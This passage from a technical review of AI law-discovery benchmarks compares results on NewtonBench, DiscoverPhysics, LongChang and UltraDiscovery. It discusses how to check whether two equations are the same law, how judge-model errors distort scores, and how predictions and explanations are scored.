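| o4-mini | 47.2 | 22.2 | 2.8 |

The higher figures given earlier for GPT-5 are from a later version and show a similar fall. All three columns use the same 36 laws, so the fall comes from the interface. The interface doesn't remove information, because with exact data a solver can recover the law's own output by working backward through the supplied equations. A perfect solver would therefore score the same in every column.

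The models lose points somewhere in that conversion. Arithmetic errors alone don't explain the loss, because GPT-5 with a Python tool still solved only 31.2% of the hard laws in complex systems. On easy laws, GPT-5 scored 92.4% for the bare equation, 94.4% in simple systems and 68.8% in complex ones.

The drop also varies by subject. Fourier's law and the speed of sound were about equally easy as bare equations, but in complex systems the models averaged 2.3% on Fourier's law and 45.0% on the speed of sound. Complex systems therefore differ in difficulty, and benchmark builders who use them should report results for each one.

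These tasks partly address the objection to BACON because the model must calculate a quantity it isn't given, as Kepler had to calculate the distances he compared. But NewtonBench names that quantity and supplies the formula for calculating it.

### Structure that the model has to think of

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, don't tell the model everything that exists in the simulated world. Their simulator moves particles around a plane. In most worlds, the force between two particles acts along the line joining them, with a strength

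F(r, qᵢ, qⱼ, t),

where r is the distance between them, t is the time, and qᵢ and qⱼ are their charges. A charge here is any property that determines how strongly a particle produces a force or responds to one. The simulator stores these two roles separately, so a particle can feel a force without exerting any. At each small time step, it adds up the forces and moves the particles.

The model has up to 16 rounds of experiments. It chooses where its particles start, how fast they move and when to measure them, and in some worlds it also sets charges. The simulator returns positions and velocities, with about 5% noise on the positions. The model can also propose a law and have a tool fit the constants.

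Wiemann and colleagues have described 11 of the 22 worlds and kept the other 11 private. Five of the published worlds change how the force between visible particles depends on distance. Two add a push from space itself, either a steady one in one direction or an outward one that grows with distance from the center. In another, the force periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. The remaining three contain hidden kinds of particle, invisible particles or an extra dimension.

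To pass a world, a model has to predict new trajectories accurately and explain the physics well in words. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each, and 50.0% when the best of five attempts counted. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% with one attempt and 36.4% with five. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1%, even with five attempts. The paper dates from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

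The two best models did badly when they had to think of something the interface didn't mention. One world has 30 fixed particles of three hidden kinds, with source strengths of +1, +3 and −2. All ten runs by the two models failed, and every submitted law gave all the particles the same strength. From far away, a +3 particle next to a −2 particle looks much like a single +1 particle, so the individual strengths are hard to determine from distant measurements. Neither model placed a test particle close to one isolated source, which would have measured its strength directly.

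The dark-matter world contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. No model proposed in any run that something invisible was present. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger to account for the extra force, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull toward the center or gave the visible particles preset orbits. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

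The submission format may make this world harder. A model can leave at most five constants for the fitting tool, but ten hidden particles on a plane have twenty coordinates. Unless a smooth cloud of matter is a good enough approximation, the model has to work out most of the positions and write them into its code. The five-constant limit doesn't explain why the verbal explanations also left out the invisible matter.

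An extra dimension can be just as hard to notice. If it curls around with length L, the force at short range follows 1/r², as in three-dimensional space. At long range it follows 1/r, as on a plane. The simulator produces this by adding the pull of repeated copies of the source, spaced L apart along the extra dimension:

F(r) ∝ Σₙ r / (r² + n²L²)^(3/2), with n running over all whole numbers.

The result is within 0.3% of a plain inverse-square force at r = L/10, but four times as strong as one at r = 2L. Measurements taken only at short range therefore give a model no reason to reject an inverse-square law.

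A model can overlook even a variable that it controls. One world has an alternating force that varies as cos(πt/2), so it changes by only about 1% in the first 0.1 units of time but has fully reversed by t = 2. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured over long times and found the oscillation. In another, it guessed a 1/r force that stayed constant over time, then chose shorter and shorter times, at which its guess looked right.

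A low score on DiscoverPhysics doesn't by itself show that a model failed to consider the right kind of law. Wiemann and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to classify the main cause of failure in 50 of its own and GPT-5.5's runs that made inaccurate predictions. Opus 4.7 judged that the model hadn't considered the right kind of law in 15 of them. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed on a test in which a particle passes straight through the source.

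### A room without a task

In all of these benchmarks, the prompt says that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that information as well. Its framework, LongChang, puts the model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asks it to explore freely and report what it learns. The model has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw, hold and release objects and build equipment, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

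Fourteen scenes each contain one altered law. In one scene, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. The model receives the objects' positions and movements, but no list of variables that might matter.

A judge model counts a run as a discovery only if the report states the law correctly and the recorded experiments support every claim in it. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other eleven models made none.

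In the records, the models responded differently to surprises. While preparing a collision test in the scene with the northward force, GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself. The model postponed the test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its plan.

Noticing that something is odd is only part of the difficulty. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose only to 28.6%. It often found part of a law and stopped. For example, in a scene where red balls attract each other, the model established the attraction in one report but not how it depends on distance. Allowing 500 turns didn't help, because the model still stopped after about 40. Being able to build equipment mattered more. Without that option, the discovery rate fell from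 16.7% to 4.8%.

The eleven zeros don't all have the same cause. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra (19.0%), but none of its reports passed the evidence check. The check is strict because a single unsupported claim fails the whole report. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, a report with ten independent claims passes only 35% of the time. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, so adding a judge from another developer would make the comparison more convincing.

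### A control scene with ordinary physics

LongChang also has a fifteenth scene, in which no law has changed. It contains three balls and a purely decorative gray tile. Without this control, a model that reports strange physics in every scene could look perceptive, because the physics really is strange in the other fourteen.

The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on the control scene. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, pushed a ball equally hard on and off the gray tile, saw it travel farther on the tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. The judge rejected all three reports by GLM-5.3 and all three by Kimi K3, but none by five other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

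The 36.1% includes unsupported explanations of ordinary physics as well as false discoveries. Three reports per model are too few to show that any model is reliable. A model that makes a false claim in half its reports would still produce three reports with no false claims one time in eight.

Benchmarks with an assigned task could also include controls. Every law in NewtonBench differs from the textbook version, so a model that has learned this can reject the textbook formula without testing it. Adding some unaltered laws, and saying in the prompt that the law may or may not differ, would remove that shortcut. The unaltered laws would also show how often a model reports an alteration that isn't there.

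### Supplying the missing idea

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that fails to find a hidden entity only needs to be told about it. It ran the same simulated world with and without an explanation of the world's hidden structure.

The world has 36 visible objects in five areas, each area with its own instruments. At the start, the model learns a theory that every object is a separate individual working at its own rate. The theory fits the introductory examples exactly but is false in general. Several objects can share one hidden identity, and each identity can act only once per time step. If three objects share an identity, they take turns, and each appears active only every third step. At the end of each cycle, scheduled maintenance merges the 36 objects into nine identities. After that, only nine objects can act in any step, so most of the world appears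 to stall.

The model has 200 actions to explain the stall and predict three readings after an intervention it has not seen. Each area allows a plausible local explanation, such as a shared power supply or a priority list, so the model has to combine evidence from several areas to find the common cause.

Li and colleagues tested eleven models in a basic set-up. Without the explanation, the models rejected the false theory in 46.1% of episodes on average, but never proposed the hidden identity. With the explanation, they requested about three times as many interventions when the evidence was spread across the areas, but established only about one more of the 18 findings the researchers had defined in advance. No model predicted all three readings correctly in either condition.

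The models therefore had difficulties beyond thinking of the hidden entity. The explanation left out many details, including which actions change an object's identity and how, and the models rarely gathered the evidence to fill them in. Most models repeated the supplied ideas in their notes, but only 3 of 261 episodes contained all the evidence for even one of the three main conceptual changes.

Running in their developers' own coding tools, two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, established 7.6 and 7.1 findings per episode, compared with 3.5 for the other models on the same versions of the world. Claude Fable 5.1 made one fully correct prediction when it was given 600 actions, the explanation, and the evidence already arranged in tables. Neither system named the hidden identity without help.

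A scripted solution takes only 39 actions, but whoever wrote the script already knew the answer. Li and colleagues have not tested people, so it is unclear how hard this world would be for a human scientist.

### How much of the objection remains

The objection to BACON applies almost in full to tasks that list the relevant inputs, including NewtonBench's bare equations. Replacing the names with var_1 and var_2, as PhysGym does, changes little, because the model still gets a list of what to measure. The objection applies slightly less to ActiveSciBench-Chem, where the model has to discard some inputs. But people still drew up the list, and it contains everything the model needs.

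DiscoverPhysics gives the model fewer hints, since its interface never mentions invisible particles or an extra dimension. But these are established ideas in physics that a language model has seen in training, so it has to recognize that a known idea applies, as scientists often do, rather than invent a new one. UltraDiscovery's shared identities are less familiar, although they resemble a computer processor switching between tasks.

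LongChang gives the model the most freedom in another way, by letting it choose its own questions and build its own instruments. But the simulator still divides the room into named objects and reports their coordinates. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter were mainly concerned with how a mind turns raw experience into such descriptions, and none of these benchmarks tests that.

Open interfaces also have a practical drawback. When eleven of twelve models score zero, the score can't rank those eleven or show why they failed. A builder can learn more by running the same world several times and varying how much the models are told. In the dark-matter world, for example, some runs could include a sentence saying that invisible particles may exist. If models then found the particles, the builder would know that they had failed earlier because they hadn't considered that possibility. If they still failed,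 the builder would know to look at how they search for the particles, or at whether the allowed measurements can locate them at all.

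## Defining and checking when two equations are the same law

A submitted law rarely matches the hidden one character for character. The model may write r√r where the simulator has r^1.5, get a constant wrong, or find a formula that works only at the distances it tried. The benchmark's builder has to decide which of these differences matter and find a reliable way to detect them.

### Five criteria, from strict to loose

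In the table, the hidden law is the altered law of gravitation, F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5, with G′ = 6.674 × 10⁻⁵. Each submission passes the criterion in its own row and fails every criterion above it.

| Criterion | Submission that passes | What differs from the hidden law |
|---|---|---|
| Same expression | 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ · m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | Nothing |
| Algebraically equal | 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ · m₁m₂ / (r√r) | The notation |
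| Equal up to the values of constants | m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | G′ is 1 |
| Equal on the tested range (within 2%, for r from 4 to 8) | m₁m₂ · (1.383/r + 7.815/r²) × 10⁻⁵ | The form of the law |
| Shares part of the structure | 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ · m₁m₂ / r² | The exponent |

The third and fourth criteria relax different requirements. With G′ set to 1, the third submission has the right form but predicts forces about 15,000 times too large. The fourth submission has the wrong form, but its predictions stay within 1.5% of the true force at distances from 4 to 8.

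NewtonBench and *LLM-AutoSciLab* both use the third criterion, which requires deciding which numbers count as constants. The hidden law contains the numbers G′ and 1.5. If both were free to vary, Newton's inverse-square law would count as the same law as the altered one, and GPT-4.1 would have passed the gravitation task.

SRBench, a platform for comparing symbolic regression methods, has a more precise rule. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, count a submission f̂ as the hidden law f* if

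f̂ − f* = a  or  f̂ / f* = b,

where a and b are any constants. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, have since updated the platform and nearly doubled the number of methods it covers.

Under SRBench's rule, m₁m₂/r^1.5 passes because its ratio to the hidden law is constant. The hidden law plus 3 newtons also passes because its difference from the hidden law is constant, although it predicts that any two bodies attract each other with at least 3 newtons of force, however far apart they are. Twice the hidden law plus 3 newtons fails because neither the ratio nor the difference is constant.

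The rule is also strict about constants inside a formula. For example, if the hidden law is the enzyme law V·S/(K + S) with K = 1, a submission with the same V but K = 1.1 has a ratio to the hidden law of (1 + S)/(1.1 + S), which rises from 0.91 toward 1 as S grows. SRBench's rule rejects this submission, while *LLM-AutoSciLab* would accept it because its criterion ignores the values of all fitted constants. "Symbolic accuracy" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

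SciLaws-Parallel gives partial credit. Huang and colleagues award 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula, 0.25 for the relevant variables or trends, 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form with most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law. If the published form were Newton's law of gravitation and the hidden law added three terms to it, a formula in which the force falls with distance would earn 0.25, Newton's law 0.5, and Newton's law with two of the three terms 0.75. Averaging these scores treats every step as equally large, so finding the last missing term counts for as much as getting from a vague trend to Newton's law.

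Once the benchmark builder has chosen a criterion, there are three common methods of applying it, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Computer algebra

SRBench compares formulas using SymPy, a free Python library for computer algebra, which rearranges formulas by exact rules. It subtracts one formula from the other, simplifies the result and checks whether any variables remain. If any do, it checks the ratio of the two formulas in the same way. For example, the ratio of r^1.5 to r√r simplifies to 1.

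No program can check every pair of formulas for equality. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class contains the formulas built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 with addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Checking whether two formulas are equal is the same problem, because they are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere. The function sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so formulas in this class can encode questions about whether an equation has integer solutions, which no algorithm can answer in general.

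NewtonBench's 14 operators can build every expression in the class, since |x| is √(x²), π is 4·arctan(1) and ln 2 is a logarithm. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and a physical law with three variables is usually far simpler.

Computer algebra fails in practice for more ordinary reasons. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, lists equivalent formulas that the SymPy check does not match. One pair differs only in that the first has v₄² − v₅² in the denominator and the second has (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅). Another pair involves the speed of light:

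−v₁ / (3.3356 × 10⁻⁹ · v₂ − 1)  and  −2.9979 × 10⁸ · v₁ / (v₂ − 2.9979 × 10⁸).

These are the same law, but the printed constants have only five digits. The reciprocal of 2.9979 × 10⁸ is 3.33567 × 10⁻⁹, which does not quite match the constant in the first formula, so the ratio still depends on v₂. An exact method treats this rounding as a real difference.

In Martinek's own procedure, a candidate must first predict the test data with a relative error below 0.000001%. The program then simplifies it with SymPy, rounds its constants to five significant digits and looks for it in a list of accepted forms. If the form is not on the list, a person inspects it later and can add it if it has at most 20% more operators and operands than the reference formula. For one problem, a distance formula containing a cosine, the list has eight entries, including one that replaces the cosine with a sine shifted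 by 1.5708 (π/2).

With this procedure, the program SymbolicRegression.jl recovered 44.7% of the laws, compared with 26.7% in an earlier study that used SRBench's rule. Better checking explains only part of the gain, because Martinek also made the search easier by limiting candidate formulas to 1.5 times the length of the correct answer. He left three of the 120 problems out of the statistics because they repeatedly caused trouble in SymPy.

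### Comparing values at many points

The second method evaluates both formulas at random inputs and compares the results. A clear mismatch at one valid input proves that the formulas differ. Agreement at hundreds of inputs is strong evidence, but not proof, that they are equal. The method also works on any Python function, including one with loops or conditions that SymPy can't easily read.

If the criterion ignores the values of constants, the program has to adjust them before it compares anything. It is safer to adjust the constants of the hidden law than those of the submission. The builder knows that G′ is a constant and 1.5 is not, whereas a submitted function may store its exponent in a variable that looks like any other constant. The test then becomes: is there a value of c for which

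f*(x; c) = f̂(x) for every allowed input x?

No value of G′ makes GPT-4.1's inverse-square law match the hidden law. Even with the best choice of G′ for distances from 1 to 10, the hidden law is about 78% above the submission at one end of the range and 44% below it at the other.

This test can accept a submission that is missing a term. If the hidden law is ax + bx² and the model submits 3x, the program can set a = 3 and b = 0 and report a perfect match. The builder should therefore exclude values of the constants that remove a term.

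Whether two equations appear equivalent also depends on the inputs used to compare them. In one of NewtonBench's chains for Hooke's law, the medium version is 2(k′ + x²) and the hard version is 2(k′ + sin(x²)). Zheng and colleagues measure prediction error on values of x spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 1, so two-thirds of them are below 0.1, where x² and sin(x²) differ by less than 0.002%. At x = 3, however, x² is 9 and sin(x²) is 0.41. An equivalence check should therefore cover every input that the oracle accepts.

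### NewtonBench's judge model

Zheng and colleagues consider rule-based checks too brittle for complicated expressions, so they use a judge model, Nemotron-ultra-253b. Its prompt contains the two equations, descriptions of the parameters, a list of rules and seven worked examples. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with YES or NO.

Under one rule, constants are interchangeable if they play the same role. For example, the judge should accept C where the hidden law has C², because a suitable value of one reproduces the other. In another example, the judge accepts a law with no constant where the hidden law has an unknown one, which is consistent with the rule because leaving out the constant amounts to setting it to 1. Symbolic accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model measured G′.

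Exponents have to match, and the prompt lists 2.02 instead of 2 and 4.03 instead of 4 as examples of wrong answers. This rule is sensible when the true exponent is a round number and the data are exact. But eight of the 108 altered laws raise a quantity to the power e (2.71828…), and the prompt doesn't specify how many digits a model must supply. For example, if a version of Coulomb's law has r^e in the denominator, a submission with r^2.72 is wrong by the letter of the rule. Yet with an adjusted constant it stays within 0.4% of the hidden law over the whole range of test distances, so two careful judges could disagree about whether to accept it.

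A third example equates √(x²) with x, which is true only if x is zero or positive. For x = −3, √(x²) is 3. The prompt also includes an instruction to rewrite ln(x²) as 2 ln(x), which has no real value for negative x. These rewritings are harmless there because masses and distances are never negative, and Zheng and colleagues draw all their test inputs from non-negative ranges. They would matter in a benchmark with negative charges, where the sign determines whether a force is attractive or repulsive. The prompt should state the allowed range of each variable so that the judge can check whether such a step is valid.

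The rule about constants also undermines some of NewtonBench's difficulty levels. Two altered versions of the radioactive decay law are

medium: N₀ · e^(−λ′ + √t)
hard: N₀ · e^(−λ′ + 3 + √t).

The hard law is the medium law multiplied by e³, or about 20. Such a factor doesn't count as a difference under either SRBench's rule or the judge's prompt, so by NewtonBench's own criterion these are the same law. Another decay chain has the same problem, with a factor of e⁻², so in both chains the scoring does not distinguish the hard law from the medium one.

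Malus's law, which describes light passing through a polarizing filter, is a less clear case. The medium version contains (2 sin θ + cos θ)² and the hard version (2 sin θ + 1.5 cos θ)². The hard law gives 2.25 times as much light as the medium one at θ = 0 but the same amount at 90 degrees, so no single factor turns one into the other. A judge that reads the rule loosely would say 1.5 plays the same role as 1, since each number scales the cosine, but a judge that compares the two curves would disagree. The builder could remove the ambiguity by marking which numbers in the hidden law may vary.

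### How reliable is 98.3% agreement?

Zheng and colleagues compared four judge models with human labels on 120 pairs of equations. Nemotron-ultra-253b and GPT-4.1 each agreed with the humans on 118 pairs (98.3%). Agreement was lower for GPT-oss-20b (90.8%) and Nemotron-nano-8b (83.3%), so the choice of judge matters.

With only 120 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the chosen judge's error rate runs from about 0.5% to 6%. The estimated error rate may also be slightly too low, because Zheng and colleagues used the same pairs to choose the judge and to measure its accuracy.

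The effect of these errors depends on how often the tested model succeeds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Here θ is the true success rate and p is the rate the judge reports. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct laws the judge accepts, and the specificity q₀ is the share of wrong laws it rejects. The table assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong laws (q₁ = q₀).

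| True success rate | Reported rate with 1.7% errors | Reported rate with 5.9% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 0% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

When 70% of submissions are correct, false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel, and the score hardly changes. When only 2% are correct, there are many chances for a false acceptance and few for a false rejection, so even a 1.7% error rate almost doubles the score.

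NewtonBench's own results suggest that false acceptances are rarer than this. In the first version of the paper, three weaker models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3) attempted each of the 36 hard laws four times in each of three settings, without a code tool. The judge accepted 7 of these 1,296 attempts, so even if all seven were mistakes, the false acceptances would be only about 0.5% of attempts.

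That figure may not hold for stronger models. A weak model often submits the textbook law, which is easy to reject. A strong model's wrong answers are more likely to be near misses, such as r^2.72 for r^e.

On hard laws in complex systems, o4-mini succeeded in 4 of 144 attempts (2.8%) and GPT-5-mini in 7 of 144 (4.9%). If the judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of incorrect formulas, the expected number of false successes is about 0.7 for each model. At 1.7%, it is about 2.4, more than half of o4-mini's total. These two scores therefore can't establish which model is better. A person could check whether the judge made such errors by reading the eleven accepted formulas.

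### Correcting the score for judge errors

Rearranging the relation gives a formula for the true rate, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The formula needs good estimates of q₀ and q₁, which come from human-labeled submissions. If both are 98.3%, the formula changes GPT-4.1's score on hard laws in complex systems from 0.7% to −1.0%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same problem with a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For a film catalog with only three labeled examples of nonexistent items, the correction pushed three of four scores below zero.

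If a judge accepts none of n submissions labelled wrong, its false-acceptance rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 0.5% therefore takes about 600 such submissions with none accepted. If half of NewtonBench's 120 pairs were non-equivalent, a perfect record on those 60 would show only that the rate was below about 5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that applying a correction based on one model's labeled submissions to every model also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. That assumption is doubtful here because of the contrast between textbook answers and near misses, so the labeled sample should include submissions from both weak and strong models.

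### The judge in SciLaws-Bench

Huang and colleagues validated their judges more thoroughly. Five domain experts labeled 135 items for each judge, and the researchers compared the judge's labels with the majority label. The judge for structure, GPT-5.4-mini, can run code as well as read formulas. Its agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

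Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The weighted version used here penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so on the five-level scale, confusing 0.75 with 1 carries one-sixteenth the penalty of confusing 0 with 1.

Weighted kappa suits an average score but not the full-recovery rate, which depends entirely on the boundary between 0.75 and 1. If a judge scored 135 items, 27 at each level, and labeled every complete law 0.75 but got everything else right, it would report a full-recovery rate of zero and still have a weighted kappa of 0.94. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.4-mini behaves like this, but a kappa of 0.84 can't rule out frequent mistakes at the top of the scale. A count of how often the judge and the experts disagreed about complete recovery would be more useful.

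GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the fourteen models tested, so it graded its own submissions as well as the other models'. Comparing its grading errors on its own formulas with those on the other models' formulas would show whether this affected the results.

### Judge errors in other mathematical benchmarks

Recent studies of judges mostly test them on answers to mathematics problems, a task similar to comparing formulas. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges. For the three best, about 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. In competition mathematics, the judges also rejected some correct solutions with unusual notation that SymPy could resolve. Judges and SymPy therefore make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them.

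Changing the judge can move scores by several points. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics from wireless communications, tested three strong models by checking answers with a fixed rule and sending the unresolved ones to one of three judges. The choice of judge changed scores by roughly 3.4 to 9.3 points but did not change the order of the models. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics problems, where Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge. Rankings within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers that used different judges.

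The order of the checks also affects the score. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), SymPy checks every answer, and a judge model then reviews only those that SymPy marked wrong. The review recovers correct answers written in unusual notation, but it can only raise the score. When most submissions are wrong, the judge reviews many wrong answers and is more likely to accept one by mistake.

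### A combined procedure

A numerical test before the judge removes most of that risk. The following procedure uses all three methods.

1. Write down the criterion. Mark the constants in the hidden law that may vary, state the allowed range of every input, and set a tolerance for exponents. Run the next step on every pair of hidden laws in the same chain, which would have exposed the two hard decay laws.
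2. Compare values. Adjust the marked constants on one set of random inputs, then compare the two formulas on several hundred others, including the extremes. Reject the submission if they differ by more than 1% anywhere. Over distances from 1 to 10, an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 leaves an error of about 2.3%, so it fails. An error of less than about 0.009 in the exponent gets through to the next step.
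3. Try computer algebra on the submissions that remain, with a time limit. Accept a submission if the program proves it equal to the hidden law with the adjusted constants. A failure to prove equality doesn't count against it.
4. Send the rest to a judge model, along with the list of marked constants, the input ranges and the largest numerical difference. The judge has to decide whether the difference comes from rounding or from another form of law. Run it twice, with the equations in the opposite order the second time, and have a person decide if the verdicts differ.
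5. Check a sample by hand. In groups of tasks with very low scores, read every accepted submission, and in groups with very high scores, read every rejected one. The people who label them should not see the judge's verdict first, because it could influence theirs.

The 1% limit suits noise-free data. With noisy measurements, even a model that has found the right form may get an exponent slightly wrong, so the builder should set the tolerance based on how precisely anyone could measure the exponent within the query budget.

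The judge in this procedure receives far fewer submissions, but they are the hardest ones, so its agreement with people on ordinary pairs no longer shows how accurate it is. The builder should instead validate it on near misses, such as r^2.72 for r^e, sin(x²) for x² at small x, or a law that lacks one small term. People can add each form they confirm to a list of accepted answers, as Martinek does, so that later runs don't need a new verdict on the same formula.

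## Scoring predictions and explanations

Besides the equation itself, a benchmark can score whether the submitted law predicts new measurements, contains the right parts, and respects known scientific constraints, and whether the model can explain it in words. The same submission often does well on some of these measures and poorly on others, and the measures sometimes rank models differently.

### Prediction on new inputs

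Held-out prediction error measures how far the submitted law's outputs are from the true ones on inputs the model did not query. It needs no judge model, and it detects wrong constants, which symbolic accuracy does not detect.

NewtonBench uses a logarithmic error. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the scorer draws N = 5,000 inputs from a distribution specific to each area of physics and computes

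RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ [log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1)]² ),

where yᵢ is the true output and ŷᵢ is the prediction. When outputs are far above 1, a prediction that is 10% too high contributes a difference of about 0.1, whatever the size of the output.

The "+ 1" changes this for small outputs, because log(1 + y) is almost equal to y when y is close to zero. GPT-4.1's inverse-square law, fitted at distance 4, predicts a force 29% too low at distance 8. Both forces are near 10⁻⁵, so their logarithms differ by only 0.0000035. If both forces were a billion times larger, the same 29% shortfall would produce a difference of 0.35. The error on a gravitation task therefore depends heavily on how many test inputs have masses large enough to produce sizable forces. If a benchmark's outputs are always positive, its builder can leave out the "+ 1".

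The scorer also removes outliers based on how far each value lies from the median. This keeps a few extreme points from dominating the average, but it may also remove the inputs on which a wrong law fails worst.

The range of the test inputs matters just as much. The formula a/r + b/r², which nearly matched the gravitation law at distances from 4 to 8, gives more than twice the true force at distance 100.

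Huang and colleagues show the same effect with real data. SciLaws-Real, the half of their benchmark that uses fixed scientific datasets, includes a task on how the proton's electric charge is distributed. GPT-5.4-mini fitted several families of formula to 37 measurements, all with an error of about 0.012. At the far end of the test range, about three times beyond the last training point, the formulas' predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

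### Forecasts of new interventions

Murphy scores forecasts and does not require the learner to recover a unique mechanism, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same response to an intervention. In the blood glucose task, the learner has six recordings of a simulated patient with diabetes and must forecast how the same patient will respond to twelve new interventions, such as a different meal or insulin dose. For each one, it sees the first 45 minutes and predicts the rest.

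For a single output, the error is

L = Σ (ŷ − y)² / (N · s²),

where N is the number of predicted points and s is a typical spread of the output. If s is the standard deviation of the test data, a forecast that always gives the average scores 1. Dividing by s² also avoids the problem with small outputs, since the error no longer depends on the units.

Point-by-point comparison works badly when the system is random. In Murphy's simulated neurons, ion channels open and close by chance, so the same input current produces spikes at different times in each run. Even the true model would often place a spike slightly too early or too late. Murphy therefore compares six summary features, including the number of spikes. On one neuron, a learned model with random channels had an error of 0.38 and one without randomness had an error of 7.41, although the two also used different fitting methods. But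 the score ignores any behavior that the six features leave out.

For chemical reactions, Murphy counts a law as a pass if its logarithmic error is below 0.05. In one task, his system submitted the true law multiplied by three factors for inputs that have no effect, and passed with an error of 0.033. In the task mentioned earlier, where only two inputs matter, his system used the right two but gave them the wrong form, and failed with 0.115. The seven-input formula from *LLM-AutoSciLab* passed with 0.018. That ranking is reasonable for predicting reaction rates, but misleading for learning what the rate depends on.

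### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated positions of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

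Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's theory, the force follows from the masses and positions, so a network that had learned the theory should need few examples. The network predicted the forces poorly. When they ran symbolic regression on its predictions, they got formulas that were unlike Newton's and that differed between sets of solar systems.

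*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that the failure persists with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens and investigates the cause. The force test measures how the network generalizes after further training, so it doesn't rule out that the network contains some usable version of Newton's law.

In a law-discovery benchmark, the model has to write its law down, so a missing law is easier to notice. The design of the test still matters, though. A question about forces exposed the network's problem, which more orbits of the same type would not have done. A benchmark builder could likewise test a submitted law of motion on a different arrangement, such as a planet that orbits two suns.

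### Recovering the reactions in a cell

Some hidden laws are networks of many parts, and a model can recover only some of the parts. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced SciGym, which uses 350 published models of biological systems. They tested six language models on the 137 smallest. Each language model received a list of the substances in a system but none of the reactions. It could change the starting concentrations and observe how all the concentrations changed over time before submitting the reactions it proposed.

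SciGym has three scores. The network score checks which pairs of substances interact. The reaction score requires each submitted reaction to have the same starting substances and products as a true one. A stricter version also requires the same modifiers, which are substances that affect the reaction's rate without being used up. The trajectory error compares the concentrations over time in the submitted and true systems.

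An enzyme reaction shows why more than one score is useful. The enzyme E binds a substance S to form a complex ES, which then releases the product P:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P.

Suppose a model submits S → P, with E as a modifier. If the complex is short-lived, the predicted amount of P may be nearly right over time, even though the submission contains neither of the true reactions. A model could also submit both true reactions with rates ten times too high. It would get full marks for reactions, because Duan and colleagues don't check the rate formulas. Only the trajectory error would reveal the mistake.

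The table gives results for four of the models, all from the first half of 2025. The reaction score is an F1 score, which combines the share of submitted reactions that are correct with the share of true reactions that the model found.

| Model | Trajectory error (lower is better) | Reaction score | Reaction score with modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.182 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.362 | 0.305 | 0.169 |
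| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.418 | 0.201 | 0.122 |
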